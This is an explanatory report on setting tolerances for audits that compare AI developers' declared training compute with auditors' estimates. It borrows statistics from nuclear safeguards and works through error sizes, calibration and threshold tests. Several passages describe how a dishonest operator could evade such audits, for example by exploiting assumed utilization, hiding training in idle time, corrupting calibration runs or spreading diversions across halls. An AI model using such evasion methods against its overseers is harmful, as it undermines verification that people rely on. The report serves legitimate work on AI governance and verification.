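# Setting tolerances for audits of AI training compute: missed violations and false alarms

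## What a compute audit compares, and why the figures never match

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building an AI model. Developers do this calculation on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, and some rules for AI depend on how much they do. One US export rule of 2025, since withdrawn, covered models whose development took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An audit compares the training compute a developer declares with an outside auditor's estimate of how much the developer's hardware did. The two figures never match exactly, even when the developer is honest, so the auditor has to decide how large a gap to accept. A limit that is too tight puts honest developers under suspicion, while one that is too loose lets a dishonest developer hide a training run within the accepted gap.

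Inspectors of nuclear plants have faced this decision for decades. They subtract the plutonium or uranium they measure from the amount in the plant's records, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Few researchers have worked out the statistics for AI chips, so much of the method has to be borrowed from nuclear inspections.

### Operations, chip-hours and utilization

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. A chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, is a coarser unit but much easier to count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the industry already bills customers in chip-hours, and that an electricity meter on each server, with cameras and seals against tampering, could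 count them.

Converting chip-hours to FLOP is harder. Every chip has a theoretical peak speed but usually runs well below it, for instance because data is slow to arrive from memory. The share of the peak that a chip reaches is its utilization. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how engineers set the work up. The same number of chip-hours can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

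Operations can also be counted in two ways. During training, chips often discard an intermediate result and recalculate it later, because storing and fetching it would take more resources. "Model FLOP" counts each operation the workload needs once, while "hardware FLOP" counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats. Each has its own utilization figure, model FLOP utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU). The distinction matters to an auditor because a developer's declaration naturally gives model FLOP, while a power meter responds to hardware FLOP.

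A hypothetical facility has 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, and runs for a 90-day quarter. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the facility performs about 3×10^26 FLOP, roughly three times the threshold in the withdrawn export rule. It uses 216 million chip-hours. If each chip's peak speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, the facility's MFU is 40 percent.

### Why the audit has to cover nearly everything

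An inspector in a data center cannot see whether anyone is breaking a rule such as "no undeclared training of autonomous agents" (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this is because, at the level of the chip, a large training run and any other AI workload both consist of basic arithmetic.

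The operator can argue by elimination, showing what most of its chips were doing and that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the compute the operator can account for. If the operator of the example facility can account for half of the quarter's compute, the other half is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, enough for a very large secret training run. If it can account for 99 percent, the remainder is 3×10^24 FLOP.

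Inspectors can count compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this among the reasons to build verification on compute, alongside the small number of companies that have much of it. Stricter rules would still require accounting for compute. One idea for a pause on AI development is to let data centers run approved, finished models (inference) and forbid all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that the checks would then have to include some way to account for undeclared computation.

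Scher and Thiergart suggest a partial way around the problem, which is to split chips into small pods, of perhaps 128, with connections to the outside too slow for the pods to train a large model together. Such a pod cannot take part in an ordinary large training run, whatever its operator declares, so nobody needs to explain all its operations. However, the limits could also hinder permitted work, such as generating images or video.

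In the framework of Baker and colleagues, accounting at a known data center is one of four checks. The other three test whether declared work happened as declared, whether it obeys the rules, and whether the developer has hidden data centers. A developer who wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so more precise audits of known sites achieve little if hidden sites are easy to run.

The tools for this are immature. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers, and thinks verification tools would let them reopen.

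### Three ways to match measured compute to declared compute

Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as verifying how much AI compute a developer used and that declared uses account for a high fraction of it. They describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips. All three rely on a separate check that the declared workloads are genuine, for example by re-running samples on a computer both sides trust.

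**Option A: assume efficient work.** The auditor counts active chip-hours, then asks how many the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU)

The result of the comparison depends heavily on the MFU the auditor assumes. Suppose the auditor assumes 40 percent at the example facility, but the developer has reached 50 percent without telling the auditor. The developer then finishes its declared work in 173 million chip-hours and can use the remaining 43 million for about 8×10^25 FLOP of undeclared work, while the declared work still appears to account for all the chip-hours. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have the auditor assume a high MFU. But if the auditor assumes 50 percent and the developer is really running at 40, the same 43 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total, appear unexplained even though the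 developer has done nothing wrong.

**Option B: estimate operations from power.** The auditor measures the chips' power draw over the period and multiplies the energy by an estimate of how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy. The result is an estimate of hardware FLOP. The declared work then explains part of it:

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × assumed ratio of HFU to MFU

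The cautious assumption here is a low ratio, and the most cautious is 1, which means the chips repeated no work. An honest developer whose chips repeated some work will again appear to have spare compute. If repeats add 20 percent at the example facility, an auditor who assumes a ratio of 1 cannot account for about 6×10^25 FLOP. The agreement could cap the ratio or forbid repeats altogether, though Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training much less efficient. The problem mostly disappears for inference, where the ratio is 1 by default.

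Energy use is also an imprecise measure of computation, because the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the number format, the temperature, the clock speed and how much data the chip is moving. A power reading may only narrow the operation count to a few possibilities, such as one figure if the chip was training a model and another if it was serving a finished one.

**Option C: match physical signatures.** The auditor again counts chip-hours, but accepts an hour as explained only if the chip's power draw or data traffic over time matches the pattern expected from the declared workload. The obvious way to cheat is to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature intact. Baker and colleagues leave open how feasible that is.

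*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this approach. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the electrical supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted the detector only to permitted work and set its threshold so that 5 percent of five-second windows in a separate recording of permitted work would exceed it. When tested on training disguised in five ways, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raises an alarm only after several flagged windows. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

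These are strong results for one chip running a small model, against an operator who does not adapt to the detector. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the same rate held across 100,000 chips, there would be about 11,000 alarms an hour. An auditor of a whole facility would need a rule for combining signals from many chips into one judgment.

Both A and B push the auditor toward assumptions that expose hidden compute, and this caution burdens honest developers. Baker and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that the auditor could assume the best MFU anyone achieves in practice, commonly around 50 percent for training, rather than a theoretical ideal. The auditor could also help the developer reach that level, perhaps with compensation. These steps shrink the gap, but the auditor still has to multiply one estimate by another.

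### Missed violations and false alarms

*Measured compute* is the auditor's estimate for the period, and *declared compute* is the total the developer reports. *Unexplained compute* is measured compute minus declared compute. If nobody has broken a rule, all of it is *honest error*, which can be positive or negative. If the developer has secretly diverted some compute, unexplained compute is the honest error plus the diverted amount, and the auditor can observe only the sum.

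The auditor picks a *tolerance* and raises an alarm when unexplained compute exceeds it. A *false alarm* occurs when error alone pushes an honest developer's unexplained compute over the tolerance. A *missed violation* occurs when a developer diverts compute but the unexplained amount stays within the tolerance. The *false-alarm probability* is the chance that an honest developer sets off the alarm, and the *detection probability* is the chance that a violation of a given size does.

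For a fixed measurement, the auditor can reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed violations, and vice versa. Suppose that in one quarter at the example facility the developer is honest, but the auditor overestimates its compute by 1.5×10^25 FLOP. In another quarter the estimate is exact, but the developer has diverted 1.5×10^25 FLOP to a secret project. Both audits find the same discrepancy between estimated and declared compute. With a tolerance of 1×10^25 FLOP, the auditor flags both quarters, and one of the alarms is false. With a tolerance of 2×10^25 FLOP, it flags neither and misses the violation. Raising the tolerance clears every quarter whose discrepancy falls between the old limit and the new one, whether or not the developer was honest.

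The trade-off between missed violations and false alarms gets worse as the honest and dishonest figures overlap more. In Kimpson's experiment they barely overlapped. With the threshold set so that anywhere from 1 to 10 percent of permitted windows could exceed it, the test detected all 188 hidden episodes and raised at most four false alarms. A facility's quarterly total is harder to judge, because a small diversion changes it by no more than honest error might. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from noise. More precise measurement helps reduce both kinds of mistake because it narrows the range in which the auditor has to guess.

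Both mistakes also do damage beyond the single audit. According to the LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an audit deters less if a cheat knows that everyone will dismiss an anomaly as a malfunction. But if the verifier treats every technical bug as deliberate, false positives soon cause the agreement to collapse. The post cites the confident but mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons as a warning about escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

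### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, called for regular audits of how AI companies use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research, serving customers and so on, and that third-party auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. The aim is to let a company prove that it is slowing down. The auditors would confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that there is no hidden use outside it.

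In the design that Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each company keeps a database of all its compute, measured in GPU-hours. Every entry records the type of chip and the time window. An entry for a research job also lists the job's owner, code and datasets, with links to any agents or further jobs it started. An entry for inference lists the account that made the request, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the output feeds back into training. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities, and estimates how much of its hardware sat idle.

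It then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the allocation, describe the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could hold that rate to about 6 percent. The report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as not advancing capabilities. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* a day after it first appeared, they said they had published it relatively quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

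In their example of an unrestricted company, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle because of spare machines, downtime and racks not yet switched on. Idle time is a legitimate category, but it is also an obvious place to hide training. At the example facility, 7 percent of a quarter's chip-hours would be about 15 million, enough for 2×10^25 FLOP if the chips were secretly working at normal speed.

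In a second example, the company has slowed down, and capabilities work takes 20 percent of compute. Suppose a regulator set that as the cap, a company reported exactly 20 percent, and the auditor estimated 21. Over two weeks at the example facility, the extra percentage point is about 5×10^23 FLOP. Someone has to decide before the audit whether a difference of that size is a violation or ordinary measurement error.

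## How large honest error is

In the last example, the auditor's figure exceeded the company's by one percentage point of its compute. To judge that gap, the auditor needs to know how far apart the two figures usually are when the company is honest. The standard deviation, written σ, measures this spread. If honest errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds of them lie within one σ of their average and about 95 percent within two. A one-point gap is ordinary if σ is three points, but error alone would almost never produce it if σ is 0.2 points.

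### Combining several errors into one number

Several smaller estimates go into both figures. An auditor who works from electricity multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. A developer may multiply the size of a model by the amount of training data. The usual way to combine the errors in such ingredients is the law of propagation of uncertainty, for which JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is the standard international guide. Suppose a result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, whose errors are independent and have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Then:

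σ_y² = (∂y/∂x₁)² σ₁² + (∂y/∂x₂)² σ₂² + …

Each derivative is the amount y moves when that input moves a little. The squared standard deviations are variances, so the rule is that variances add. Unexplained compute is a difference, whose derivatives are +1 and −1, and both square to 1:

σ²(unexplained) = σ²(measured) + σ²(declared)

The same rule applies to percentage errors when quantities are multiplied. If the auditor knows the energy to within 1 percent and the operations per unit of energy to within 2 percent, the error in measured compute is √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 percent. This is less than the sum of 3 percent because independent errors often partly cancel. The auditor should reduce the largest error first, since halving the error in operations per unit of energy would lower the total to 1.4 percent, while halving the error in energy would lower it only to 2.1 percent.

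The formula treats y as a straight-line function of its inputs over the range of the errors. When that approximation is too crude, the guide recommends simulation, according to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* by Burr, Bonner and colleagues.

If two inputs share a source of error, the formula needs another term:

\+ 2 (∂y/∂x₁)(∂y/∂x₂) cov(x₁, x₂)

The covariance, cov, is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign. Suppose the example facility has two halls that each do half the work, and the auditor measures each to within 2 percent. The error in the total is 1.4 percent if the two errors are independent, and 2 percent if both meters share the same calibration fault.

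When two measurements share an error, much of it can cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Sandia Labs' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for a nuclear accounting program, gives the calculation for a plant's stock of material. The operator measures the stock at the start and end of each period with the same uncalibrated bias, so most of that bias cancels when the inspector subtracts one figure from the other. A compute auditor could get the same benefit by using the developer's own log of chip-hours, since a mistake in the log would affect measured and declared compute alike. However, a false entry would also cancel, so a low σ obtained this way would do little to help the auditor detect a false declaration.

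### Random and systematic error

Random error varies independently from one audit to the next, while systematic error keeps the same sign and size. Both occur in the power sensor built into Nvidia's chips, which Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared with an external meter in *Part-time Power Measurements*. They repeatedly measured the energy of a test program on one card. With more repetitions, the random scatter between trials fell to about 0.5 percent, but the average settled about 5 percent too low. The likely cause of this systematic error is the resistor that the sensor uses to read the current. Its resistance differs slightly from the nominal value, and the difference stays with the card.

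Yang and colleagues also found a large random error. On the A100 and H100, two data center chips, the sensor records only a quarter of the running time. When a test load switched between high and low power in step with the sensor, the standard deviation of the error reached 30 percent. Adding short delays reduced the standard deviation to below 5 percent, because the sensor then caught different parts of the load.

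Errors can average out across many cards, but one card's 5 percent bias will persist from quarter to quarter. If the biases of 100,000 cards are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 percent, the error in their total is 5/√100,000, or less than 0.02 percent. Yang and colleagues warn that this averaging is likely but not guaranteed. If a manufacturer fitted the cards with a bad batch of resistors, the total would shift. An auditor would probably install separate meters instead of trusting sensors inside the developer's chips, but those meters could also share a calibration fault.

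Uncertainty about the energy per operation is probably a bigger problem in a quarterly audit than meter noise, which averages away over a long enough observation (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The same paper found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied almost twofold with the numbers the chip was multiplying, and more than tenfold with the number format. If a developer does the same kind of work every quarter, a wrong estimate of the energy per operation pushes every audit in the same direction, but if the mix of work changes, part of the error becomes random.

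The timing of an auditor's readings can determine whether an error is random or systematic. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw its throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while training Llama 3. This variation causes random error if the auditor takes readings at a few random hours, but systematic error if the auditor always takes them at noon.

### Published error sizes

Most published figures cover one part of the calculation or come from a small experiment, so none can be used directly as σ for a data center.

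The best-documented figure for honest error concerns the compute a developer declares. Developers often estimate this as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the factor of 6. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2N operations, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4N. For a model that activates only some of its parameters at a time, N counts the active ones.

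The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The computation attention needs grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 6ND gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06×10^25, about 6 percent more. Around 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a more recent model, in which the omitted attention operations were only about 2 percent of the total.

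This is a small error for deciding whether a model is above a legal threshold, but not for an audit. If a developer's declaration for the example facility is 6 percent too low, about 1.8×10^25 FLOP will appear unexplained every quarter. The error always has the same sign, so it will not average out. The two sides can avoid it by agreeing on a detailed counting rule before the first audit.

Comparing two estimation methods gives a much larger error. The "hardware-based" estimate multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilization. The "parameter-based" estimate is 6ND or a refinement of it. Erben and colleagues report that the two give similar answers when all the inputs are available, and differ by at most a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. The factor of two applies to outsiders working from public information. Utilization is usually between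 20 and 60 percent for language models, so someone who knew only the example facility's chips and running time could estimate its quarterly compute at between 1.6×10^26 and 4.7×10^26 FLOP. An auditor with access to the site should be able to make a far more accurate estimate. Erben and colleagues still recommend that rules allow some margin of error, and the European Union's guidelines allow 30 percent.

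Recomputation affects audits that estimate compute from power use. If the chips discard all the intermediate results of the forward pass and repeat the whole pass later, training a model with N parameters takes 8N operations per token instead of 6N, so hardware FLOP exceeds model FLOP by a third. Repeating only selected parts adds fewer operations. For the selective method in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), the ratio of hardware to model FLOP is roughly 1 + s/(6h), where s is the length of the training texts in tokens and h is the width of the model's internal layers. With texts of 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, hardware FLOP exceeds model FLOP by about 8 percent.

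An auditor who can inspect the training code can calculate the ratio between hardware and model utilization, which then adds little error. Without the code, the difficulty, as Scher and Thiergart describe, is that a workload's model FLOP depends on model utilization, which is harder to measure than hardware utilization.

A 2026 experiment tested how well an observer could estimate training compute without seeing the code. The estimator used the power draw, memory activity and data traffic of two Nvidia V100s, an older chip. The experimenter calibrated it on two thirds of 88 training configurations and tested it on the rest. The best version had a median error of 10.4 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, this corresponds to a σ of about 15 percent. The estimator was much less accurate on workloads the experimenter designed to mislead it.

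A total over many jobs can have a smaller percentage error than the estimate for any one of them. If a facility runs 100 jobs of equal size, each with an independent error of 15 percent, the error in the total is 1.5 percent. Adding up jobs does not reduce the percentage error from sources that all the jobs share, and it helps very little in a quarter when one giant training run accounts for most of the compute.

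### Why cautious assumptions do not remove the error

Assuming high efficiency, or no repeated operations, removes a guess from the calculation, but the difference between the assumption and the truth is still there. It becomes a bias that always makes the honest developer look worse:

unexplained compute = diverted compute + bias + remaining error

The bias can be very large. Beam's developers report an MFU of 21 percent in steady pretraining, the main stage of training, and 18 percent once they include the slow warm-up after restarts. In a later stage with longer texts, the median was 13.7 percent. An auditor who counts chip-hours and assumes an MFU of 50 percent would accept only 36 percent (18/50) of the pretraining chip-hours as explained. The other 64 percent would look like possible hidden work, although the developer had just used its chips inefficiently.

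The auditor could raise the tolerance to 64 percent of chip-hours so that an inefficient developer passes. A developer that reaches 50 percent utilization could then use nearly two thirds of its chip-hours for something else without being flagged. An auditor that assumes the same utilization for every developer will either wrongly flag inefficient developers or let efficient ones hide violations.

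Number formats raise the same problem. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the length of the numbers it works with is halved. If a chip runs jobs in several formats at once, its utilization reading does not separate them. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total. That caution is reasonable for a legal threshold, but in an audit the overestimate would appear as unexplained compute.

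To shrink the bias, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a realistic MFU, giving inefficient developers technical help and capping repeated operations. The auditor could base the assumed MFU on what similar workloads have achieved on similar clusters, or on a theoretical model of the workload. The auditor could also monitor the chips' power patterns, which might change if a new technique raised efficiency above the assumed value. Technical help would mean transferring technology, possibly to a rival state, though Baker and colleagues think efficiency could improve only to a limited extent.

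However, some inefficiency is legitimate. A company may run its chips below their best throughput to answer users faster, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could confirm the faster service from the customer's side. They also note that the two cautious assumptions cannot both hold for training, because a developer that avoids all repeats cannot also reach the highest efficiency.

Measuring each developer's efficiency seems better than any of these assumptions. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the auditor already re-runs samples of declared work to check that they are genuine. If the trusted computer used the same kind of chips, timing those runs would also show how many chip-hours the work needs. The remaining bias would be the error in that measurement, plus any difference between the samples and the rest of the quarter.

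### Estimating σ from calibration runs and past audits

An auditor can estimate σ from the bottom up, by listing the sources of error and applying the propagation formula, or from the top down, by looking at how much measured and declared figures have differed. Nuclear inspectors do both. Burr and colleagues use the term "dark uncertainty" for cases where the observed differences are larger than the known errors together predict. One of their examples is a method that infers uranium enrichment from gamma rays. Bottom-up calculations put its random error at 0.5 to 1 percent, but comparisons for drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4 percent. Compute auditors have much less experience with their instruments, so a σ based only on specifications would probably be too low.

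The top-down method carries over to compute fairly directly. In each audit period, the auditor runs several calibration jobs with known operation counts on the developer's chips, and records the percentage error d of each estimate. The model that Burr and colleagues use for inspections then becomes:

d = S + R

S is an error common to all the jobs in one period, and R is an error that varies from job to job. The scatter among jobs within a period gives the variance of R. The variance of S is the variance of the period averages, minus the share of it that R explains:

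var(S) ≈ var(period averages) − var(R)/n

where n is the number of jobs in each period.

In nuclear inspections, S changes between periods mainly because inspectors recalibrate their instruments. An error that never changes shifts every period's average by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the scatter between periods. Calibration jobs reveal this shift because the auditor knows how much compute they really used. Past audits of ordinary work are weaker evidence. If unexplained compute has been 2 percent in every audit, the auditor may have a faulty conversion factor, or the developer may have been diverting 2 percent all along. Past audits can serve as data on honest error only if the auditor has some other reason to believe the developer was honest.

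Calibration jobs also have to resemble the real work. Nuclear inspectors often measure items that differ from the ones they calibrated on, and Burr and colleagues treat the resulting item-specific bias as a separate problem. A conversion factor fitted to text models could similarly be wrong for video models. The developer may also interfere with calibration. Kimpson, who studies how to detect hidden training from a chip's current, warns that a corrupt calibration recording can cause failures that go unnoticed. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to classify training as permitted work, and later miss it without raising any alarms on declared work. A developer could also make its calibration jobs unusually erratic, which would lead the auditor to overestimate σ and accept larger gaps.

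### What happens if σ is wrong

If the auditor underestimates σ, honest developers set off more false alarms than the auditor expects. Suppose the auditor estimates σ at 3 percent of the facility's compute. If errors are normally distributed, a tolerance of 1.65 times that estimate should give a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, and a tolerance of 3 times the estimate about 0.13 percent. The next table shows the actual probabilities if the true σ is larger.

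| True σ | False alarms with the tolerance at 1.65 × 3% | False alarms with the tolerance at 3 × 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 0.13% |
| 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 20% | 6.7% |

Underestimating σ increases false alarms by a larger factor under the stricter target. If the true σ is twice the estimate, false alarms become four times as common with the lower tolerance and about fifty times as common with the higher one.

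Even an unbiased estimate of σ can be too low by chance when the auditor has little data. Burr and colleagues consider an inspector with three past inspection periods of ten paired measurements each, where S and R are equally large. If the inspector sets the limit at 1.65 times the estimated σ, there is only a 0.38 chance that the false-alarm probability is 5 percent or less. To be 99 percent confident that it is, the inspector needs a multiplier of 2.94, or 2.52 if S is a quarter the size of R and 4.23 if S is four times as large as R. The thirty measurements contain only three independent values of S, so more measurements within the same three periods would not help much.

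The example facility has an estimated σ of 3 percent. Raising the multiplier from 1.65 to 2.94 to allow for having too few past audits would raise the facility's tolerance from about 1.5×10^25 to 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

Errors may also not be normally distributed. Nuclear inspectors usually assume that the error in a plant's material balance is close to normal, because it combines many separate measurements. A data center with thousands of unrelated jobs may be similar, but one large run with one uncertain efficiency figure is not. Occasional big mistakes, such as a log file that omits a whole rack of chips, make extreme errors more common than in a normal distribution with the same σ ("heavy tails").

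Heavy tails can make false alarms rarer or more common, depending on the tolerance. For one standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same σ), an honest error exceeds 1.65σ only 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a normal distribution. But it exceeds 3σ about 0.7 percent of the time, five times as often as under a normal distribution. Keeping false alarms very rare therefore requires knowing most about extreme errors, for which there is the least data.

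An inspector can set a limit without assuming that errors follow a distribution of any particular shape, but this requires a lot of past data. Burr and colleagues calculate that an inspector needs data from 130 inspection periods to be 99 percent confident that the range of past errors covers at least 95 percent of future ones. Collecting that much data would take more than 32 years at four audits a year, or five years if reports came every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest.

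### An error model for the example facility

The calculations that follow require a value of σ for the example facility. The errors below are hypothetical and apply to a case where the two sides have agreed how to count operations and the auditor has corrected any known bias, so that honest error averages zero.

| Source of error | Kind | Percent of quarterly compute | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled jobs differ from the rest of the quarter | Random | 2.0 | 6.0×10^24 |
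| Records of restarts and idle time are inexact | Random | 1.3 | 3.9×10^24 |
| Conversion from energy to operations is slightly off | Systematic | 1.5 | 4.5×10^24 |
| Meters share a calibration error | Systematic | 1.0 | 3.0×10^24 |

If the four errors are independent, the two random ones combine to 2.4 percent and the two systematic ones to 1.8 percent. Together they give:

σ = √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0 percent of 3×10^26 FLOP = 9×10^24 FLOP per quarter

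This σ is optimistic compared with the published figures. It is about a fifth of the σ that the two-chip experiment implies for a single job, and a mistake in the counting rule or the recomputation ratio could easily cause a larger error. An auditor could probably achieve a σ this small only with site access, good calibration data and many jobs to average over.

The systematic part of the error is unknown before the first audit but stays the same from one audit to the next. If the auditor's conversion factor and meters overstate compute by 1.8 percent, an honest developer's unexplained compute will average 5.4×10^24 FLOP per quarter, with a random scatter of 7.2×10^24 FLOP from quarter to quarter. When the auditor adds up several quarters, the random errors partly cancel, but the systematic error adds another 5.4×10^24 FLOP each quarter.

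## Where to set the alarm in a single audit

In the error model, σ is 9×10^24 FLOP per quarter, or 3 percent of the example facility's compute. From σ, the auditor can calculate how often an honest developer will exceed a given tolerance and how much compute a dishonest one can divert before an alarm becomes likely.

### The threshold test

Let U be the unexplained compute and E the honest error, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the developer is honest, U = E. If the developer has diverted M FLOP, U = M + E. The diversion shifts the distribution of U to the right by M and leaves its width unchanged. Sandia Labs likewise describes the goal of nuclear accounting as detecting a shift in a distribution.

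The auditor sets the tolerance at kσ, where k is the multiplier, and raises an alarm if U is larger. The calculation uses a standard function, Φ(x), which is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point x standard deviations above its average. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1.645) is 0.95. Then:

false-alarm probability = P(E > kσ) = 1 − Φ(k)

detection probability = P(M + E > kσ) = P(E/σ > k − M/σ) = Φ(M/σ − k)

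The last step works because the bell curve is symmetrical. If M is zero, the second formula gives the false-alarm probability, as it should. If M equals the tolerance, it gives Φ(0), or one half. The audit then has only an even chance of catching the diversion, because honest error is as likely to mask part of it as to add to it, so a cheat can sometimes hide more than the tolerance.

The alarm should go off only when measured compute is too far above declared compute. If it is far below, the auditor should look for a broken meter or an inflated declaration, but the shortfall is not direct evidence of diversion. In a single audit, random and systematic errors add to σ in the same way, so the distinction between them doesn't matter.

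### The smallest violation the test can catch

Suppose the rules fix both the false-alarm probability and the detection probability. The false-alarm probability determines k. For 5 percent, k is 1.645, because Φ(1.645) is 0.95. The detection probability determines how far M must lie above the tolerance. For 95 percent, M/σ − k must also be 1.645. If z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to each probability, the smallest violation that meets both requirements is:

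M = (z for false alarms + z for detection) × σ

With 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection, M is 3.29σ. The next table gives the result for other pairs.

| False-alarm probability | Tolerance | Smallest violation at 80% detection | At 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 2.12σ | 2.56σ | 2.93σ | 3.61σ |
| 5% | 1.65σ | 2.49σ | 2.93σ | 3.29σ | 3.97σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 3.17σ | 3.61σ | 3.97σ | 4.65σ |
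| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 3.93σ | 4.37σ | 4.74σ | 5.42σ |

Much stricter limits on errors raise the smallest detectable violation only moderately. At 95 percent detection, cutting the false alarm rate fiftyfold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, raises it by less than half. Swapping the false alarm rate and the miss rate leaves it unchanged. An audit with 1 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection has the same smallest detectable violation, 3.97σ, as one with 5 percent false alarms and 99 percent detection.

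At the example facility, a false-alarm probability of 5 percent gives a tolerance of about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The smallest violation that the audit catches 95 percent of the time is about 3×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the quarter's compute. If the developer diverts 10^25 FLOP, the audit detects the diversion with probability Φ(1.11 − 1.645), or about 30 percent.

These figures assume that the auditor knows σ. If the auditor raises the multiplier to 2.94 to allow for estimating σ from only three past audit periods, the smallest detectable violation at the example facility rises to about 4.1×10^25 FLOP.

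### Why a cleverer rule would not help

The auditor might look for a better rule than a simple threshold. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule is best for choosing between two fully specified explanations of some data. Of all the tests with a given false-alarm probability, the one with the highest detection probability raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above a cutoff. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed figure is under the two explanations. For an audit, it is the probability density of U if the developer diverted M, divided by its density if the developer was honest. For two normal distributions with the same σ, it equals:

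exp[(M × U − M²/2) / σ²]

For a suspected diversion of 3×10^25 FLOP at the example facility, the ratio is 1 when U is 1.5×10^25, so that value is equally likely under diversion and honesty. A U of 2×10^25 is about six times as likely under diversion as under honesty, and a U of 1×10^25 is about six times as likely under honesty.

The ratio always rises with U, so a cutoff on the ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on U. That cutoff depends only on σ and the false-alarm probability, so the same cutoff is best for every size of diversion, and the auditor does not have to guess how much a cheat would take.

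The proof applies only to tests that use the single number U, so an auditor with other evidence, such as the pattern of each chip's power draw, may do better. The proof also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If errors have heavy tails, the likelihood ratio can rise and then fall as the gap grows, because a huge gap may be more typical of a lost log file than of a diversion of the expected size. Applying the rule strictly could then clear the largest gaps, though in practice an auditor would investigate them anyway.

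The more serious risk is that honest error does not average zero. A constant bias has the same effect on U as a diversion of the same size. For example, the 6ND shortcut can leave 6 percent of operations out of a declaration. That is 2σ at the example facility, so an honest developer who used the shortcut would set off the alarm in 64 percent of quarters. Kimpson found an extreme case when he tested a current monitor. He left idle time out of the recording that defined permitted work, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

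An auditor can also divide the facility into sections and give each its own tolerance. According to Sandia Labs, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed that if the overall false-alarm probability stays the same, this does not improve detection of losses spread over several sections and may reduce it. They considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found the same limitation with systematic errors.

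For example, suppose the facility has ten equal halls with independent errors, and the developer diverts 3×10^25 FLOP evenly across them. One test of the total catches this 95 percent of the time. Ten separate tests need a multiplier of 2.57 each to keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5 percent, and at least one of them catches the diversion only 49 percent of the time. If the developer instead diverts 10^25 FLOP in a single hall, separate tests would catch it more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the total, and would also show which hall to inspect. However, a developer who knew about the separate tests could spread the work across halls.

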